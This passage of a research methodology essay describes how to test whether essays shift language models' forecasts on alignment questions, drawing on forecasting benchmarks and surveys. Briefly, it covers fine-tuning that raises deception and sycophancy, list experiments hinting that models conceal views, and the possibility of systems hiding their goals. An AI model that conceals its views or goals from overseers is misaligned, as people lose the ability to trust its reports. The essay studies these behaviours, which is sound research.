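A model might also respond to the year 2030 itself, without using any forbidden knowledge. To check, the authors set the cutoff near the models' release and moved the forecast date as far as 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, but usually by much less than the gap between real and fake dates. They therefore treat a failure as a serious warning rather than proof of leakage. They didn't test reasoning models, which may follow the instruction better.

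A fake date works for economic statistics but not for a question about a named company or election. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which the model gets only a date and a question about an outcome that appears only in later text. In a validation run, the researcher could provide the question and date without background and check whether the model gives higher probabilities to questions that resolved yes than to those that resolved no. Some difference is natural if the questions vary in difficulty, so a control model whose training data excludes the outcomes would help here too.

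The second fake-date test also suggests that validation on past questions could understate how much an essay shifts the same model's forecasts on unresolved questions. The model's training data may already cover the circumstances an old essay describes, while an essay about the future may contain new information.

### Building a question set: ForecastBench

The surest way to prevent leakage is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this on a large scale. Some of its questions came from four prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest were generated from five databases using templates. One of the generated questions was whether the number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%.

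Every two weeks, an automated system drew 1,000 questions, equally from each source and spread across topics. Half were about combinations of events, such as the probability that two would both happen. Each database question required forecasts at eight horizons, from a week to ten years. Developers had 24 hours to answer, and a model that skipped a database question got a forecast of 0.50. The rule for skipped questions would suit an alignment test, where models might otherwise score better by refusing the hard questions.

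Superforecasters clearly beat the best model in the original study. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had caught up with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system, the leading one, was the first to rank above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. On database questions, 17 systems ranked above superforecasters in preliminary results.

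However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time, and that developers can now prepare for the templates. These points are fair, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the comparison. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

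### A crowd forecast in the prompt

ForecastBench also shows how much adding a single number to a prompt can change a model's forecasts. Its prompts for market questions include the market price, which is in effect a crowd's probability, from ten days before the forecasts are due. The organizers run their own baseline models on the same questions with and without this price.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed the results using the benchmark's score, which is roughly

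(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

A score of 100 is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 50. The baseline models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The price therefore accounts for nearly all of these models' apparent skill, and departing from it made their forecasts slightly worse.

As of August 11, 2026, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions, and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Many other entries' forecasts were very near the market price. They may have copied it, but good forecasters should often agree with a good market anyway.

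Crowd forecasts can also reach a model through its training data. For example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons.

Many essays on alignment state a probability, so a validation run should also score those probabilities. If a model's forecasts after reading the essays are no more accurate than the essays' own figures, the model has at best learned which essays to copy.

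### Predicting the results of AI research

Questions about AI experiments are closer to alignment than questions about elections or share prices, and they resolve quickly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would work better, such as two methods for getting around a model's safety training. Off-the-shelf models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance, even when a retrieval system gave them relevant papers.

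Newer models do better, though on a different task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to machine-learning programs and then ran the changed programs. They asked for improvements half the time and for plausible changes that would worsen results the other half, to get outcomes in both directions. Five models predicted the effects of 269 changes. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time and Kimi K3, the weakest, 69%. All five underestimated large effects.

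The researchers also varied how much information they put in the prompts. Some contained only a description of the idea, others added the changed code, and the fullest also included a description and sample of the data. Only Opus 5.5's improvement from the shortest prompt to the fullest was clearly larger than the noise. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 hardly benefited, so relevant text may not help models that are unable to use it.

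Past results seem to be more useful. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings. Knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 within the same setting and also helped in other settings. Across 13 models, adding this knowledge could improve the ranking of ideas more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort. This is good evidence that a supplied text can improve forecasts about AI research, but records of similar experiments are much stronger evidence than the general arguments in most alignment essays.

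*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the questions closest to alignment itself. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. A forecaster saw 100 examples from a dataset and gave the probability that training on it would significantly increase a particular misbehaviour. Such an increase occurred in about 22% of the test cases, so always answering no would be right about 78% of the time. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on equal numbers of yes and no cases, where GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% right and Claude Fable 5 got 51.0%.

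Another measure, AUROC, is how often a forecaster gives a yes case a higher probability than a no case. Random guessing scores 0.50, and raising every forecast by the same amount doesn't change the score. The 17 frontier models scored 0.48 to 0.65. A specialized system scored 0.80. It had one model inspect the data and used a simple statistical formula to combine that model's ratings with two base rates.

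When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four inputs in its prompt, its AUROC rose to 0.785, nearly as high as the specialized system's. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the roughly 0.17 it would have scored by always answering 0.22. The extra text helped it rank the cases but didn't lead it to sensible probabilities, so a validation run needs both measures.

A researcher could adapt these questions to test source texts. The collection includes harmless datasets that could serve as placebos. It also includes versions of ordinary training data in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples are bad, and a good forecaster's estimates should generally rise with that percentage. Someone who hasn't seen the results could write an essay arguing for each answer. The outcomes came from the researchers' own experiments, so models released before the September 2026 paper are unlikely to have seen them.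 The main weakness is that the experiments used multiple-choice tests to determine the outcomes, which may not reflect how the models behave in open conversation.

### Setting a pass mark

The researcher has to decide what counts as success before seeing any results. Suppose there are 120 questions, 60 of each outcome, and a pilot suggests that the average shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.50 in log-odds. The standard error of the separation is then

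0.50 × √(1/60 + 1/60) = 0.091.

The run can reliably detect a separation of 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.26. A model that started at 0.50 on every question would reach this by moving to 0.53 on those that resolved yes and 0.47 on the others. A reasonable pass mark would then require that:

- the whole 95% confidence interval for the separation is above zero
- the mean Brier score, weighted to the original share of yes outcomes, is better with the essays than with no text or the placebo
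- the model's forecasts score better than the probabilities stated in the essays, where there are any
- the result holds without the questions on which the date-only probe suggests that the model remembers the outcome

A model can fail this test because it follows good and bad essays alike, in which case its shifts on alignment questions deserve little weight. But the separation will also be near zero if the essays contain no useful evidence and the model sensibly ignores them. To tell these cases apart, the researcher can add a text that should help, such as a recent market price. If the model's forecasts improve with the price but barely move with the essays, it may be judging both correctly, and the researcher needs more informative essays before drawing a conclusion.

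A researcher who adjusts the prompt after a failed test needs to try the new version on questions they haven't already used, because enough attempts on the same questions will eventually produce a pass by luck.

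## Applying the test to disputed alignment questions

Suppose a model passes the validation test and the researcher then gives it an essay on alignment. Its probability that researchers will solve alignment before 2040 rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Nobody can score either forecast for 13 years, and perhaps not even then, because people may still disagree about what "solved" means.

Old forecasts are often vague in this way. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. "Doom" is just as vague, since according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* it can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, which could have very different probabilities.

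The long horizon adds to the difficulty. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes a New York Fed analysis of decades of predictions by professional economists, who were fairly accurate in the near term but overconfident about conditions a year or two ahead. We can learn little about longer periods from forecasting competitions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average question in one competition that included superforecasters stayed open for 214 days.

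Models have also learned the arguments about alignment and the opinions of the people who make them. A model that reads an essay by a famous pessimist may recall that person's p(doom) and move towards it, however good or bad the argument is. Kauk found that models commonly answer about 10%, which may partly come from such published opinions. Newer models agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% at the cheap end to 13% at the expensive end, so the starting forecast depends on which model the researcher picks.

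### Rewriting a vague question

McCaslin and colleagues had to turn experts' loose ideas into questions that someone could settle. One expert suggested watching for a "great technical alignment feat" by 2027. In the rewritten question, either of two events would count:

- An AI system matches the best 2023 results on at least one of three benchmarks, and a panel of alignment researchers agrees that its approach has no substantial alignment problems and wouldn't develop any at a larger scale.
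- The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, or a panel that Olah nominates, judges that progress in understanding language models has been at or above the 80th percentile of expectations.

Someone could settle this question, but it differs slightly from the original. One of the benchmarks consists of Atari games, so a harmless game-playing program might satisfy the first condition. Good progress in interpretability could satisfy the second without making any system safe. The question writers' template required them to look for such cases, in which the answer would be yes although the event they cared about hadn't happened, or no although it had.

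Another of their questions has a different flaw. It resolves yes if no AI system is both generally capable and aligned by 2070, which would also be true if nobody had built a generally capable system. If they had learned that the answer was yes, the concerned experts would have multiplied their estimates of extinction risk by 1.5 on average, while the superforecasters would have multiplied theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took a yes to mean that generally capable AI had probably not been built.

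A better version of "Will researchers solve AI alignment before 2040?" therefore has to separate the arrival of very capable AI from success in aligning it. It could read:

- Question: In a survey that takes place in January 2040, will at least 70% of AI safety researchers agree that developers can reliably prevent the most capable AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody intended?
- Respondents: a random sample of at least 200 people who published on AI safety at three named conferences in 2038 or 2039.
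- Condition: the question counts only if, by the end of 2039, at least one AI system outperforms human experts on a named set of tests.
- Missing survey: the question is void if nobody completes the survey by the end of 2040.

The researcher would ask separately for the probability that the condition holds. An essay about rapid progress might raise that probability but lower the forecast for alignment, because researchers would have less time. A single question would combine the two effects and might show no shift.

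The new question measures what researchers believe, and they could be wrong, especially if a system learns to hide its goals. The 70% threshold is also arbitrary. Still, comparing answers to the two questions lets an experimenter check whether an essay changed the model's forecast of the same outcome or its interpretation of "solved". If the essay changes the forecast for the vague question but not for the precise one, it more likely changed the interpretation.

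### Does success on resolved questions carry over?

There is a reasonable case that the test carries over to alignment questions. Judging evidence is partly a general skill, so a model that follows bad arguments about elections and computer chips will probably follow bad arguments about alignment too. There is also some evidence that long-range forecasting is possible. McCaslin and colleagues cite research by Philip Tetlock and others in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple base rates on at least some types of question, though they were much less accurate than the experts' two-year forecasts.

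The best evidence against this comes from human forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about the short-, medium- and long-term future. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the Institute published a follow-up report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compares participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so participants' near-term accuracy gave almost no help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust.

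This result is weaker than it sounds. With only 38 questions, luck strongly affects each person's score, which would push any correlation towards zero. Superforecasters and experts were also almost equally accurate, so their short-term scores gave no reason to prefer one group's long-term views. The study also compared people's accuracy with their opinions, whereas a source-text test measures how opinions change. The closest equivalent would be to check whether the models that respond best to essays on resolved questions also respond similarly to one another when given essays on alignment.

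Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. A model that passes a validation run on one technology may therefore fail on another.

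Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. A model could do well in a validation run by leaning towards the status quo, and a good score would then be little evidence of how well it judges alignment in 2040. Researchers should include both rules in the validation run and require the model to beat them.

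A study of AI systems supports the same conclusion. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined ways of getting true answers from a model when people can't check them. Some methods learn from easy questions with known answers before moving to harder ones, much as a validation run does. Others use no known answers and look for patterns, such as internal activity that represents a claim and its denial as opposites.

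The methods worked well in ideal conditions, but none coped reliably with three complications:

- Statements differed in some conspicuous way besides their truth. On political claims, most methods sorted statements by political leaning, although the prompt asked about truth.
- The training examples were lopsided, for instance with almost no malicious computer commands among the safe ones.
- Some questions had no correct answer. The researchers mixed political value judgments with solutions to maths problems, and hoped for middling scores on the value judgments. Many methods were at least as confident about those as about the maths, and one ended up marking every liberal answer as correct.

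Canavan and colleagues warn that testing such methods only on ordinary benchmarks would make them look better than they are, and that failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm. Their experiments used Llama 3.1 models that answered without reasoning, and combining maths with politics made it artificially easy to tell the two kinds of question apart. Newer models reading essays may do better, but the first complication could still easily arise in a validation run. If the optimistic essays mostly proved right on the resolved questions, a model that simply follows optimistic essays will pass. The researcher can prevent this by choosing equal numbers of optimistic essays that proved right and wrong, and doing the same for pessimistic ones.

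### Tying a distant question to nearer ones

Conditional trees, which connect a distant question to earlier events that would change the forecast, are one way to get some feedback before 2040. McCaslin and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which earlier events would change their minds about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Other participants then estimated how likely each event was and what their extinction forecast would become if it happened.

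An event is informative if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. McCaslin and colleagues measured this as the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that learning the answer would remove on average. If c is the probability of the event, u the present forecast, u₁ the forecast if the event happens and u₀ the forecast if it doesn't, then

share removed = 1 − [cH(u₁) + (1 − c)H(u₀)] / H(u),

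where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) measures the uncertainty in a forecast of p.

One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would shut many people out of bank accounts, elections or other essentials. If that happened, their estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.1% to 10%. If it didn't, the estimate would have to fall to 0.05% to be consistent. The formula then gives 25%, which is very high for such an unlikely event. The average for all eight superforecasters was 3.55%, and this one person accounted for nearly all of it.

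Even so, superforecasters found the interview questions more informative than popular questions from forecasting sites. None of the ten popular questions averaged above 0.28% in their ratings, and among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. Experts rated the question about aligned AI in 2070 most informative, at 14.71%, while superforecasters rated it at 0.37%. Experts also gave 4.19% to a popular question about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, which superforecasters rated at 0.14%. Because the two groups differed so much, a researcher should let each model estimate which events would change its own forecast.

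Seven superforecasters also estimated combinations of events. They gave a 2.82% chance that two warning signs would both appear: experts would judge cheap, extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030, and AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response. If both appeared, their average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%. Otherwise, by the martingale rule, it would fall to (0.94 − 0.0282 × 6.21)/0.9718 = 0.79%, so the most likely outcome is a small drop in estimated risk.

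For a source-text test, a tree can show where an essay has its effect. Take the earlier example of a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems by 2030. Two essays could raise the forecast for alignment by the same amount for different reasons:

| Forecast | No essay | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a detection method by 2030 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| They solve alignment if they find it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
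| They solve alignment if they don't | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| They solve alignment (overall) | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Essay A changed only the forecast about 2030, so the researcher can score its effect then. If researchers have found a method by that time, the forecast's Brier score will have improved from 0.64 to 0.36. If they haven't, it will have worsened from 0.04 to 0.16. Essay B changed only the links between that event and alignment, and events up to 2030 can't show whether those changes were correct.

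The method has weak points. McCaslin and colleagues say it isn't known whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and their forecasters often struggled at first to give consistent ones. Estimates also changed between surveys. Over several months, one superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%. News or further thought may explain these changes, but both were larger than the effect of most events in the study. A model's estimates could also vary between runs by more than an event's effect, so its tree needs repeated runs.

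### How people respond to the arguments

Two surveys measured how arguments about AI risk affect people's estimates, and both show why the controls matter. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

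In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, including the speed of change and the spread of catastrophic tools, raised estimates most. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second species, came next. Arguments about black boxes, large impacts and interactions among many agents ranked lower, and an appeal to expert opinion came last.

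One commenter suggested a plausible reason for that last result. The argument mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%, while the participants' average estimate was 24% before they read anything, so some may have moved down towards the experts' number. An alarming essay that includes a modest probability could lower a model's forecast in the same way.

One of the eleven arguments, a placebo, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst at raising estimates but ranked third for compellingness. The ranking of the other arguments isn't very reliable, since each had only about 45 readers. If 20% of an argument's readers raised their estimates, the standard error would be about six percentage points.

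Adding counterarguments made a much bigger difference. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments after each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice.

The other survey, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), took place at a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Nate Soares gave a short talk, and Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

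The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The more people already knew about the subject, the less their estimates rose.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

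Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the survey paper. The numbers may still be right, but someone without a stake in the result should repeat the survey. The audience was also self-selected. Its median estimate was already around 50% before the event, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the Harvard question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

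There was no comparison event, so the survey can't separate the effect of the book's arguments from the effect of spending an evening thinking about extinction. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they consider a sign of genuine updating. I don't find this convincing, because a good speaker can make people both more worried and more certain with a weak argument.

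The differences by familiarity suggest a test for models. If the arguments moved newcomers because they were unfamiliar, models that learned the book's arguments in training should shift less after reading it. The book came out in 2025, so a researcher could compare models trained before and after its publication. Those models would differ in other ways too, so the researcher should also give them an essay that is new to both, as a control.

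### Why agreement among models is weak confirmation

If Claude, GPT and Gemini all raise their forecasts after reading the same essay, the effect isn't peculiar to one model. But their agreement may be only slightly stronger evidence that the essay is good than one model's response would be, because all three could miss the same flaws in it.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tried to measure how much three older models' mistakes overlap. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Spiro subtracted the outcome from each forecast and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably memorized barely changed the correlation.

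By the same formula as for copies that vote, k models with a correlation of r are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3). Adding models barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.3 here. With the same correlation, even the 241 models in Kauk's study would be equivalent to no more than 1.3 independent forecasters.

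However, part of Spiro's correlation is automatic. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, so they will be correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters pick their numbers independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and half the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

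0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

That correlation is higher than the one Spiro found, even though these forecasters share no mistakes. A fairer calculation would measure the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no, which removes the part that arises only because the forecasts track the outcomes.

Other studies avoid this problem and still find a lot of overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

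*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared newer models' forecasts on 113 resolved questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 differed more. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best combination of five forecasts lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. With so few questions, the order is more reliable than the exact figures. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also found that an algorithm for combining 15 models' forecasts gave more weight to models with unusual errors than to the most accurate ones.

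Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Researchers should therefore measure how much the models' errors overlap on the validation questions, and check whether the same essays make their forecasts worse.

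Agreement between models and people isn't independent confirmation either. Spiro compared the topics on which models and Metaculus forecasters gave probabilities that were too high or too low. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. This correlation is based on five topics, but it fits the idea that models pick up human biases from human writing.

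### Whether a stated number is what the model would otherwise give

All these comparisons use numbers that models give when asked directly. A company might have trained its model to sound calm about AI risk, and the GPT-4o experiment with reassured audiences suggests that forecasts can easily shift for such reasons. Social scientists use list experiments to study opinions that people may be unwilling to admit. Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.

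The model gets a list of statements and reports only how many it agrees with. Half the runs use four ordinary statements, two true and two false, such as "Dolphins are mammals" and "The Earth is flat". The other half add a sensitive statement, such as "Torture can sometimes be justified". If the average count rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the model agreed with the added statement in about 30% of the runs that included it.

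Chupilkin ran each version 100 times. Adding a placebo, a false statement about the sun, didn't change the counts. Claude and Gemini accepted all four sensitive statements at least some of the time in the lists. When Chupilkin asked directly, Claude rejected all four and Gemini accepted only the one on mass surveillance. GPT-5 accepted only the mass surveillance statement, in both formats.

Chupilkin interprets the differences as concealed approval, but cautions that the method doesn't uncover a model's "true beliefs". I doubt that concealment explains them. The method protects people because nobody can tell which statements they counted. In this test, anyone can see that exactly two of the four ordinary statements are true, so a count of three reveals the model's opinion. The list format may have led Claude and Gemini to read "can sometimes be justified" more literally. The placebo doesn't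 rule this out, because it was plainly false under any reading.

The experiment is still useful as a check on whether answers depend on the format. Nobody seems to have tried it with forecasts, but a researcher could add the statement "The probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is above 20%" to a list of ordinary statements on which the model's answers vary. Suppose the counts imply that the model agrees in 35% of runs, but its direct forecasts exceed 20% in only 5%. The stated number would then be a poor guide to how the model treats the risk in other settings. Running the lists with and without the essay would show whether the shift also appears when the model doesn't have to state a probability.

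### What to report and what to conclude

Another researcher should be able to repeat the test from the report, and a reader should be able to see how much the result depends on particular choices. The report should therefore include:

- the full prompts, with the resolution criteria, the stated date and the exact model version
- every text, with its author, its date and whether the model probably saw it in training
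- the average forecast in each condition, with the number of runs, the confidence interval and the number of refusals
- the forecasts for the reversed question and for any nearer questions in a tree
- the validation results, including failed attempts
- the original plan and any later changes
- any interest the researchers have in the result, such as having written one of the texts

Suppose an essay raises a model's forecast from 0.30 to 0.40, a placebo raises it to 0.32, and the difference is well above the noise. The researcher can conclude that something in the essay moved this model's answer to this question. If the forecast still shifts after the researcher removes the essay's conclusion and its author's name, the arguments are a more likely cause. They may still be bad arguments, since models also respond to impossible statistics.

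The weight the shift deserves depends on how the model did in validation. A small shift doesn't prove that the model evaluated the essay and rejected it, because the model may have already learned the arguments in training, or its forecast may have stayed close to a memorized number.

Testing many texts can show how stable the model's forecast is. A forecast of 0.30 is unreliable if good essays on each side can move it anywhere between 0.10 and 0.60. If they all leave it near 0.30, it is stable but could still be wrong.

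None of this gives the researcher a better estimate of whether alignment will be solved by 2040. The essay has to improve forecasts that someone can score. If it made the model expect a reliable test for deception by 2030, and researchers find one by then, that will support this part of the essay's argument, but not its claim that such a test would be enough to solve alignment.
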